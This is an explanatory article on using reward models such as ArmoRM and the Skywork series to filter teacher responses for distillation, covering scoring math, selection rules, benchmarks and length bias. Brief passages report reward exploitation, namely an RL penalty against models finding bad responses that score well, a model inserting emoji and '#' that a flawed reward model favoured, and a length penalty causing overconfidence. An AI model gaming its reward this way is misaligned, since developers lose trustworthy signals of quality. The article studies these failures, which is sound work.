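# Reward-model scoring as a filter for distillation data: how it works and where it fails

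## What reward models are and how they filter training data for a student model

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on text that another, the teacher, writes. Developers use it to give a small or new model some of the abilities of a stronger one without paying people to write examples. Recent cases in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) include AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, which learned from DeepSeek-R1, and DASD-4B-Thinking, which learned from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

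A teacher model's responses vary in quality, so developers often generate more than they need and discard some. A reward model is a common tool for deciding which to discard. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to indicate how good people would find the response.

### Distillation by supervised fine-tuning

In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models, Lambert distinguishes two senses of "distillation". In the older, technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). In the everyday sense, the student trains on the teacher's finished text, which a developer can filter before training begins. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades each token, so there are no teacher responses to filter.

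Training on finished text uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's response, and p is the probability that the student assigns to each token. Training raises those probabilities. The formula doesn't account for the quality of the response, so the student is trained to reproduce wrong steps and rambling endings in the same way as correct answers.

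A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can produce both responses with such flaws and good ones to the same prompt. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) shows 16 attempts at one small programming exercise by a teacher early in its own training. Four passed the tests. One of these was 6,945 tokens long and consisted of a correct program followed by unrelated code for Android phones. Another solved the exercise in 114 tokens.

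Giving the teacher more attempts can help the student. When the teacher in *RARE* (2025) made eight attempts per question instead of one, one student's score rose from 71.3 to 78.3 on one dataset, but only from 76.9 to 77.0 on another. The extra attempts yielded more usable examples as well as better ones, so selection alone does not account for the gain.

### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one labeled better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI asked contractors to rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs per ranking. OpenAI then removed a language model's final layer, which predicts the next token, and trained the model to output one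 number instead.

The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to the labels. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the reward model predicts that people would choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 82% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

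During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen response. In this example, the loss is about 0.20 if the labeller chose A and about 1.70 if the labeller chose B, in which case the update moves the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of pairs, the model comes to give higher scores to the kinds of response labellers tend to choose.

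For filtering, it matters that the predicted preference depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would also give an 82% chance that the first response is preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a developer could add any constant to all the scores for one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, without changing any predicted preference. OpenAI had to set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

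The other is noise. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models are least accurate where people find the choice hardest. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported that its helpfulness reward model picked the labellers' choice in 80.7% of pairs where they had called one response significantly better, but in only 54.7%, close to chance, where they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta argued that the clear cases matter most, but filtering may well involve many unclear ones, because one teacher's responses to the same prompt can be very similar.

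### From prompts to a training set

Using reward models to build fine-tuning data was an established idea by 2023. In *Llama 2*, Meta credits a 2022 paper for picking the best of several responses by reward, and a 2020 paper for a similar way of fine-tuning on the selected responses. In April, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning), sampled several responses per prompt, fine-tuned on the highest-scoring one and repeated the cycle. They also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter student on responses selected from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. In July, Meta reported that it sampled responses only from its largest Llama 2 chat model, kept the highest-scoring ones and fine-tuned the smaller models on them.

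The basic pipeline has changed little. A developer first collects prompts that resemble the tasks the student will face. These often come from public datasets, and the developer discards the original answers, as in *SimCT* (2026).

The teacher then writes several responses to each prompt. Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more in *Lecture 2* of the same course, and Meta used a similar number for Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The developer also sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the teacher chooses tokens. If it is too low, the responses are nearly identical and there is little to choose between, but Dong and colleagues warn that a weak model may start producing random symbols if it is too high.

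Next, the reward model scores each response together with its prompt. Although it was trained on pairs of responses, it can score one on its own. A selection rule uses the scores to choose a smaller dataset, on which the student trains with the ordinary SFT loss. The scores normally aren't used after selection, so a response that barely passed selection counts as much in training as the best one.

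### Four selection rules on one table of scores

The choice of rule can change the dataset as much as the choice of reward model. Take three prompts with four responses each, and these invented scores:

| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a pancake recipe | 2.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| B: a contract summary | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| C: a proof in number theory | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.7 |

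Best-of-N selection, which many papers call rejection sampling, keeps the highest-scoring of the N responses to each prompt. Threshold selection keeps every response at or above a fixed score, here 1.5. Top-share selection ranks all the responses together and keeps a fixed fraction, here the top quarter (three of twelve). Best-and-worst pairing keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected.

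| Rule | Keeps from A | Keeps from B | Keeps from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Threshold of 1.5 | 3.1, 2.6, 2.4, 1.9 | 1.8 | nothing |
| Top quarter | 3.1, 2.6, 2.4 | nothing | nothing |
| Best-and-worst pairing | 3.1 over 1.9 | 1.8 over −0.2 | 0.7 over −1.5 |

Best-of-4 and the top quarter each keep three responses, but they share only one. Best-of-4 keeps a response to every prompt, including a proof that scored only 0.7 and may be wrong. The top quarter contains only pancake recipes. Lambert works through a similar table and warns that ranking all responses together can favour easy prompts.

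Threshold and top-share selection are forms of pooled selection, which compares scores across prompts. The missing zero point makes these comparisons unreliable. Adding 3 to all of C's scores, for example, leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, and best-of-4 still keeps the same three responses, but the top quarter now consists of two proofs and one recipe.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Dong and colleagues call comparison across prompts meaningless for reward models that learned only from same-prompt pairs, so they mainly rank answers within each prompt. Meta found that its reward models' scores agreed well with people's ratings of individual answers on a seven-point scale, even though the models had trained on pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) adds that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a single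 prompt, so developers could collect and train on cross-prompt labels too. They could also start from absolute ratings, as Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did for the open reward model ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Selecting from answers pooled across prompts can therefore work, but pairwise training does not guarantee it, and a developer would need to check the particular reward model on the particular mix of prompts.

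Best-and-worst pairs are usually used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. For example, *BEACON* (2025) used a reward model from the open Skywork series to score 16 responses per prompt, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

The labels only rank the two responses against each other, so the "chosen" response may still be poor and the "rejected" one may be fine. In the table, A's rejected recipe outscores B's chosen summary. Developers can add conditions that each pair must meet. For the helpfulness data in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the best response had to score above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, and neither response could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Those scores came from a general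 language model rather than a reward model. In the invented table, a minimum gap of 1.5 would remove the pair for A, and a minimum chosen score of 1.0 would remove the pair for C. Developers can also pair responses other than the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks seven points along each prompt's range of scores and compares all 21 pairings.

### Answer checkers and LLM judges

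For mathematics and programming, developers often use another filter, an answer checker, which is a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against unit tests. A checker has no learned preferences, so a response doesn't benefit from being longer or more polite. However, it checks only the final answer or the code. The 6,945-token response with the Android code passed because the checker extracted the program and ignored the rest, but SFT would have trained the student on the whole response. Checkers are also harder to use for tasks such as summarizing a contract or advising a friend, which usually have no known answer to match.

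An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade responses. The developer can change the judge's standards by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model's standards are fixed by its training. The judge can also explain its grade. *From Large to Super-Tiny* (2025) uses an LLM judge to remove weak responses from a large model's output before training smaller models. Judges typically grade on a short scale, which suits filtering by a threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026), for example, uses a small judge model to grade synthetic question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 and keeps only those graded 4 or 5.

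Judges can cost more to run than reward models, especially when the judge is a large model. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, found that judges' scores can be erratic on unusual tasks. In a 2024 comparison on RewardBench, which tests how often a scorer prefers the better of two responses, Wang and colleagues reported 89.0 for ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, against 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge and 83.3 for GPT-4o. These results are weak evidence about current judges, but they show why a reward model of that size looked attractive for grading large datasets.

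Developers can also combine these tools, for example by using a checker to remove wrong answers and then a reward model or judge to choose among the correct ones.

### Filtering once and reinforcement learning

The same reward model can also drive reinforcement learning, and the two uses carry different risks. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then writes the next response. OpenAI's method for InstructGPT maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

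objective = average of [r(x, y) − β × log(p_new(y | x) / p_start(y | x))]

The penalty exists because a model trained to maximize reward can find bad responses that score well. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Filtering once before training has no such loop. The teacher generates its responses without feedback from the scores, which are used only to select among them. If the reward model overrates some odd feature, the filter can make that feature more common in the data, but it cannot cause the teacher to produce more extreme versions. Selection also limits the benefits of filtering, because if all 16 responses to a prompt are wrong, best-of-16 keeps a wrong one.

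Repeated filtering lies between the two. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best responses, then sampled from the improved model and filtered again. In an early run, their reward model mistakenly gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the "#" sign, and the language model soon began to insert both at random. The researchers noticed because the filtered data had become less diverse, and fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected samples before fine-tuning.

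## How ArmoRM and the Skywork models turn a response into a score

The features a filter favours depend on its reward model's design and training data, and ArmoRM and the Skywork models differ in both. ArmoRM, which university researchers released in 2024, predicts 19 ratings of a response and combines them into one score. The Skywork models, which the company Skywork AI released later that year, output a single score directly. Their developers focused mostly on choosing the training pairs.

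ArmoRM and the Skywork models both became popular. ArmoRM led the RewardBench leaderboard when it was released, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was the most downloaded of the five reward models in that study.

### ArmoRM: from 19 ratings to one number

ArmoRM's starting point is a version of the language model Llama-3 8B that had already learned to score responses from preference pairs. It reads the prompt x and the response y together, and at the last token its final layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h(x, y). Wang and colleagues added a linear layer that turns this list into 19 ratings:

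rᵢ = wᵢ · h(x, y), for i = 1 to 19

Each wᵢ is a list of 4,096 learned weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

The 19 ratings come from eight public datasets. Five of the ratings are from HelpSteer, where about 200 people in the United States graded helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Another five are from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 was the grader. The rest cover safety, code and overall quality. Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1, then fitted the linear layer to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. They preferred ratings to pairs because a pair label records only which response is better, so a response graded 5 against one graded 1 gets the same label as a 3 against a 2. They left the rest of the network unchanged at this stage, so ArmoRM can use only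 the information that the earlier reward model had learned to extract.

A second, much smaller network, the gate, decides how much each rating counts. It sees only the prompt, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

R(x, y) = sum over i of gᵢ(x) × [rᵢ(x, y) − λᵢ × v(x, y)]

Here gᵢ is the gate's weight for rating i, v is the predicted HelpSteer verbosity rating, and λᵢ is a fixed number that sets how strongly verbosity counts against rating i. The gate was trained on preference pairs using the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the score difference is first multiplied by a trainable number β, which starts at 100.

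Suppose a small version of ArmoRM had only three ratings, with λ at 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and with no weight on verbosity itself. Two responses to a cooking question get these invented ratings:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Verbosity | Helpfulness after penalty | Safety after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Short | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

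The long response's helpfulness after the penalty is 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety a weight of 0.1, the long response scores 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.488 and the short one scores 0.562. A best-of-2 filter therefore keeps the short one. Without the penalty, the long response would score 0.810 and the short one 0.746, so the filter would keep the long one.

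Suppose the same ratings were given for a question about mixing cleaning products, and the gate put 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety. The long response would then score higher, 0.754 to 0.716. Both scores are far higher than for the cooking question, although the ratings are identical. This is a problem for pooled selection because, although the ratings share a common scale, the gate learned only from pairs of responses to the same prompt.

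Wang and colleagues give an example on ArmoRM's documentation page. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and the response is a list of nine words, one of them repeated. On HelpSteer's scale of 0 to 4, ArmoRM predicted ratings of 2.8 for helpfulness (people had given it 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2).

The three ratings with the largest net weights in that example were code complexity (0.199), verbosity (−0.109) and instruction following (0.079). It is odd for code complexity to have the largest weight when the response is a list of synonyms. But the gate was trained only to predict preferences, and when ratings overlap, it can use one in place of another. The weights therefore show exactly how ArmoRM computed a score, but their labels may not explain why a response is good.

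The documentation's sample code also cuts off the combined prompt and response at 4,096 tokens. A developer who copies it to filter long reasoning would score some responses without their endings.

### What the verbosity penalty does and does not guarantee

Wang and colleagues added the penalty because they found that most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. The gate's weights cannot be negative, so without the penalty the final score would tend to rise with verbosity.

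They chose each λᵢ so that the penalised rating has a Spearman correlation of zero with the verbosity rating across UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares the order of two sets of numbers. It is 1 if ranking the responses by verbosity and by rating gives the same order, −1 if it gives opposite orders, and 0 if the rating has no overall tendency to rise or fall with verbosity.

The idea is easier to see with ordinary (Pearson) correlation, where λ is the slope of the best-fitting line. If helpfulness rises by an average of 0.05 for every 0.1 rise in verbosity, the slope is 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 × verbosity from helpfulness removes the trend.

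This condition applies to UltraFeedback as a whole, but best-of-N selection compares responses to a single prompt. Four invented responses show how the two can differ:

| Prompt | Response | Verbosity | Penalised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question | Shorter | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A factual question | Longer | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| An essay | Shorter | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| An essay | Longer | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Across all four responses, the Spearman correlation between verbosity and the penalised rating is zero. Yet for both prompts the longer response has the higher rating, so best-of-2 keeps it. The essays are wordier but have lower ratings on average, which cancels out the trend within each prompt when the correlation is computed across all four responses. A developer who uses best-of-N therefore needs to check the correlation among responses to the same prompt.

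The appropriate penalty also depends on the teacher. UltraFeedback dates from 2023, and the slope of predicted helpfulness against verbosity may be different for a newer model's responses. If the slope is 0.8, a λ of 0.5 leaves a slope of 0.3, and the filter still favours verbose responses. If the slope is 0.2, the same λ overcorrects and the filter favours terse ones.

Verbosity here is a predicted rating, not a token count. People gave the nine-word list of synonyms a 2 out of 4, the middle of the scale, so they were not just counting words. Two responses with the same predicted verbosity get the same penalty even if one has twice as many tokens. If the extra tokens raise the other ratings, the penalty does not remove that increase.

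Even on UltraFeedback, the condition applies to each rating separately, not to the final score. The gate mixes the ratings with weights that change from prompt to prompt, and the final score can still be correlated with verbosity even when each rating has zero rank correlation with it.

Wang and colleagues did not report testing the penalty on its own. The complete ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from, but that gain also reflects the new ratings and the gate. Measuring how much length bias remains would require testing the finished model directly.

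### The first Skywork models: a simple score and selected pairs

The first Skywork models have neither separate ratings nor a gate. In Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, the developers describe replacing the final layer of two existing chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, with a layer that outputs one number:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Both Skywork models were trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. This loss has no explicit correction for length, so any resistance to length bias has to come from the training pairs.

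Liu and colleagues also tried seven other losses on the larger model, and none beat Bradley-Terry's average of 93.8 on RewardBench. One of these losses trained the model to score every chosen response above zero and every rejected response below zero. This would have given zero a fixed meaning, which matters for filtering by threshold, but the model's average was only 87.6, with the largest drop on ordinary chat. A response that loses one comparison may still be better than the winner of another, which could explain why such absolute targets work badly with pair labels.

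The training set, Skywork Reward Preference 80K, has 81,973 pairs from public sources:

| Source | Pairs | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 | Prompts and responses written by Llama models; about half are mathematics |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Rejected responses that look good but contain specific errors |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Pairs that people rated for helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Refusals preferred for harmful requests, and compliance for harmless ones |

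The OffsetBias pairs, about a tenth of the dataset, target length bias and similar shortcuts. A reward model that prefers the longer or more polished response will get many of them wrong, so training on them pushes it to use other evidence. In the Magpie pairs, the better response was chosen using ArmoRM's scores, so the Skywork models are not independent of ArmoRM.

To test their selection, Liu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on three datasets. It scored 86.9 on RewardBench with an existing mixture of about 700,000 pairs, 91.8 with all 378,000 pairs from the new sources, and 92.5 with the selected 80,000. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of sources. The later selection added 0.7 points while making the dataset nearly 80% smaller.

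The maintainers of RewardBench then warned that about 5,000 Magpie prompts might overlap with the test. Liu and colleagues removed the affected pairs and retrained the models as v0.2. RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. The researchers had also reached 96.8 with an unreleased version of the larger model, but said it was unclear whether such scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the test.

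### Skywork-Reward-V2: how people and models labelled millions of pairs

By July 2025 the same company had a second generation of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which kept the single score and the Bradley-Terry loss but used different training data. The team collected 40 million public preference pairs, over 99% of which contain text written by language models, and trained eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the 26 million pairs that passed checking.

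The checking had two stages. The first ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs:

1. People checked a small set of pairs, following written guidelines for each type of task. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The developers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the pairs that people had checked.
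3. They looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong answer led to a search for eight similar pairs. A correct answer with 60% confidence led to four, and one with 90% confidence to only one.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs. Their instructions included up to eight similar examples with human labels.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human review. The developers trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. For an experimental version, they also trained on the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels swapped.

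People then reviewed samples of these automatic decisions and agreed with 86% of those to keep a label and 92% of those to swap one. When a first-generation 8-billion-parameter Skywork model made the decisions instead, they agreed with 69% and 57%.

Fewer than 20 annotators did the human work over about nine months. Liu and colleagues say people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, the total would be closer to 100,000, so human-checked pairs were probably well under 1% of the final training set.

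Several experiments tested what produced the improvement. Using an early 16-million-pair version of the data, the developers compared models after the eight rounds of the first stage. The scores are averages over benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no checking | 72.2 |
| Checking by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Full method, with bad pairs removed | 79.0 |
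| Full method, with bad pairs' labels swapped | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced almost no gain, but a model trained on only 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

Human labels also helped more when annotators had more support. In a smaller experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of the task and what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they had the full guidelines and tools. Much of the benefit thus came from careful checking rather than first impressions.

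A reward model's size and training data are not enough to predict how well it will score responses. The V2 models built on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B are the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but they average 85.8 and 79.3 across seven benchmarks.

### Comparing the models on seven benchmarks

Most reward-model benchmarks contain sets of responses in which one is known or judged to be better. The reward model passes an item if it gives that response the higher score, so random guessing gets about half of the pairs right. Liu and colleagues used seven:

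- **RewardBench** has 2,985 pairs covering ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.
- **RewardBench 2** uses new prompts written by people and asks for the best of several responses. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with more than one correct answer.
- **PPE Preference** asks which of two responses a user chose on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. It has about 16,000 pairs.
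- **PPE Correctness** asks the reward model to pick out correct responses to problems with checkable answers. Each prompt has 32 responses.
- **RMB** covers helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of everyday task. GPT-4 rated the responses and people verified the data.
- **RM-Bench** tests whether a reward model notices small errors, such as a changed word that makes a statement false, when the responses also differ in style.
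- **JudgeBench** pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

The table shows the percentage scores that Liu and colleagues report. "V2" is the regular model based on Llama-3.1-8B, and "V2-40M" is the experimental version that was also trained on the swapped pairs.

| Benchmark | ArmoRM | Skywork v0.2, 8B | Skywork v0.2, 27B | V2, 8B | V2-40M, 8B |
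|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.4 | 93.1 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 66.5 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE Preference | 60.6 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.6 | 62.5 | 61.9 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | 64.6 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.2 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 59.7 | 62.9 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Average | 67.4 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

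ArmoRM's RewardBench score here differs from the 89.0 in its own paper mainly because that figure included an extra category of older test sets.

The older models score much closer to V2 on RewardBench than on the other tests. On PPE Correctness, ArmoRM and both first-generation Skywork models score only 61 to 63, so they are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. A high RewardBench score also became a weak sign of quality as developers copied what worked. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data. The leaderboard also changed slowly. In September 2025, the larger Skywork v0.2 model was still fourth, the smaller one eleventh and ArmoRM twenty-fourth, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

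RM-Bench provides the clearest evidence that using these models to filter distillation data is risky. Each of its hard pairs contains a correct response in a plain style and a wrong one in a more polished style. ArmoRM chose the correct response in 55.8% of them, the smaller Skywork v0.2 model in 49.3% and the larger one in 42.1%. A filter using the larger model would have kept the wrong response more often than the right one. The OffsetBias pairs in that model's training data evidently did not prevent this.

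The training pairs may be largely responsible. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on the same v0.2 pairs, and the model scored 42.4 on the hard set, nearly the same as the 27-billion-parameter version. V2 scored 86.5 and V2-40M scored 93.5. Removing the overlapping prompts from the first dataset unexpectedly lowered the smaller Skywork model's overall RM-Bench score from 71.8 to 64.7 and raised its RewardBench score.

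Liu and colleagues removed training pairs whose prompts shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter search found no further overlap, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain V2's results. V2 is still weak at judging whether a response follows precise instructions, such as a required format. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests this, V2-40M scored 67.8, far above the larger v0.2 model's 37.5, but a filter using V2-40M would still miss many violations that a short program could catch.

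Newer systems beat the regular V2 model on some benchmarks. *Skill-RM* (2026) supplies a 27-billion-parameter general language model with packaged instructions for evaluating responses. It averages 86.2 on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 85.6 for the regular V2 model, but V2-40M's published scores on all three are higher. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a checklist for each prompt, an overall grade and automatic checks of verifiable requirements. It came first on RewardBench 2 in a comparison that included the regular V2 model.

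When Liu and colleagues pooled the verdicts of all the language models they had used for labelling, the group beat V2-40M on two tests of correctness, scoring 87.8 on JudgeBench and 89.6 on PPE Correctness. V2-40M did better on the other five benchmarks. The evidence supports V2 as one of the strongest reward models that output only a score, and because it is small, it takes little compute to run on large datasets. Where correctness matters most, a strong LLM judge may be the better filter, particularly since these comparisons predate the best general models of late 2026.

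### Why thresholds do not carry over between models

A developer who replaces ArmoRM with a Skywork model cannot keep the same thresholds. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models, measured the average score gap between the better and worse response in RewardBench pairs. Each category had 200 pairs, except verbosity, which had 95.

| Category | Skywork v0.2, 8B | ArmoRM | Ratio |
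|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.4 | 0.08 | 80 |
| Safety | 9.4 | 0.10 | 94 |
| Correctness | 4.5 | 0.02 | 225 |
| Verbosity | 5.2 | 0.05 | 104 |

The difference comes from the training. Skywork's score goes directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, where a gap of about 4.6 corresponds to 99% confidence. ArmoRM's score is a weighted average of ratings from 0 to 1, minus the penalty, so the gaps are small. During training, β compensates by multiplying them. At its starting value of 100, it turns a gap of 0.02 into 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. A developer who put the same gap into the formula without β would get 50.5%, barely above chance.

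Suppose a pipeline keeps a preference pair only if the chosen response scores at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. A typical pair in Nadaf's test would pass easily when scored with Skywork v0.2, but almost every pair would fail when scored with ArmoRM.

Multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 100 would not solve the problem. The ratios in the table run from 80 to 225, so a conversion that suits helpfulness would be wrong for correctness. A high benchmark score does not help either, because most of these benchmarks check only which response scores higher, not by how much.

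Best-of-N selection avoids the issue because it uses only the order of the scores for each prompt. A developer who needs a threshold can score a sample of the teacher's responses with the new reward model and choose one after reading some of the responses near each possible threshold.

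## What theory predicts when the highest scores are kept

Best-of-N selection needs no threshold, but it still favours any feature that raises the score. If a reward model gives a small bonus for length, the selected responses will be longer on average than the teacher's responses as a whole. We can estimate the difference with a simple model.

### From a small bias to a shift in the dataset

Suppose that, among a teacher's responses to one prompt,

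score = quality + b × length

b is the size of the length bias. Quality and length are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Real responses don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the results below are illustrations.

The score's variance is 1 + b², so its correlation is b/√(1 + b²) with length and 1/√(1 + b²) with quality. For b = 0.5, these correlations are 0.447 and 0.894.

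The highest of N scores lies, on average, some number of standard deviations above the prompt's mean. This number is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, and it measures the strength of selection. For N = 5 it is 1.16. Because average length rises in a straight line with the score in this model,

shift in length = (correlation of score with length) × (selection strength)

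The same formula holds for quality. With b = 0.5 and N = 5, quality rises by 0.894 × 1.163 = 1.04 standard deviations and length by 0.447 × 1.163 = 0.52. If the teacher's responses to a prompt average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, the selected ones average 352.

A reward model with no bias would have raised quality by 1.16, so the bias reduces the gain by only about a tenth. A developer who checked only the quality of the selected responses could easily miss the bias.

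Much weaker correlations still affect length when N is large. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured an average within-prompt correlation of 0.10 between score and length, ignoring sign, across five reward models with 64 responses per prompt. At N = 64 the selection strength is 2.34, so a correlation of 0.10 would make the kept responses longer by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, or 23 tokens in the example. A correlation of −0.10 would make them shorter by the same amount.

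| Selection | Strength | Quality shift, b = 0.5 | Length shift, b = 0.5 | Length shift, correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Best-of-5 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.77 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| Best-of-64 | 2.34 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0.23 |

Selection strength grows slowly with N, and doubling the strength of best-of-5 takes about 60 responses per prompt. In this model, the ratio of length shift to quality gain is always b, so a larger N increases both in the same proportion.

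The assumption that quality and length are independent often fails, because a fuller answer can be a better one. If their correlation is 0.2, even selecting with a perfect reward model lengthens the data by 0.23 standard deviations at N = 5. A shift in length therefore does not prove length bias.

The formula applies to any other feature that affects the score, such as a confident tone. Removing one bias slightly strengthens selection on the rest. If the score also includes 0.3 × confidence, with b still at 0.5, best-of-5 raises confidence by 0.30 standard deviations. Without the length term, it raises confidence by 0.33. The effect can be larger when features are correlated. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning case in which a length penalty made a model overconfident.

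### Pooled selection also changes the mix of prompts

When a developer keeps the top share of a whole dataset, the selection strength is how many standard deviations the average score of the kept responses is above the mean of all responses. If scores are normally distributed, the selection strength is about 1.16 for the top 30% and 1.75 for the top 10%. With b = 0.5 and the same average score for every prompt, keeping the top 10% raises average quality by 1.57 standard deviations and average length by 0.78.

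Best-of-5 keeps 20% of the responses but selects only as strongly as keeping the top 30% of a pool, because it has to keep one response for every prompt.

In practice, some kinds of prompt score higher regardless of the answer. Suppose half the responses are to recipe prompts and half to proof prompts, the scores within each kind have a standard deviation of 1, and recipes average 1 point higher. Keeping the top 30% of the pool gives a dataset that is 77% recipes, and keeping only the top 10% raises that to 87%. Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant, so the 1-point gap may have nothing to do with quality.

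Differences in average score between prompts also weaken the selection for quality. Suppose prompts' average scores vary as much as quality does within a prompt, again with b = 0.5. Keeping the top 10% then raises within-prompt quality by 1.17 standard deviations instead of 1.57. It also raises the average prompt constant by 1.17 standard deviations, so the filter selects for high-scoring prompts as strongly as for good answers.

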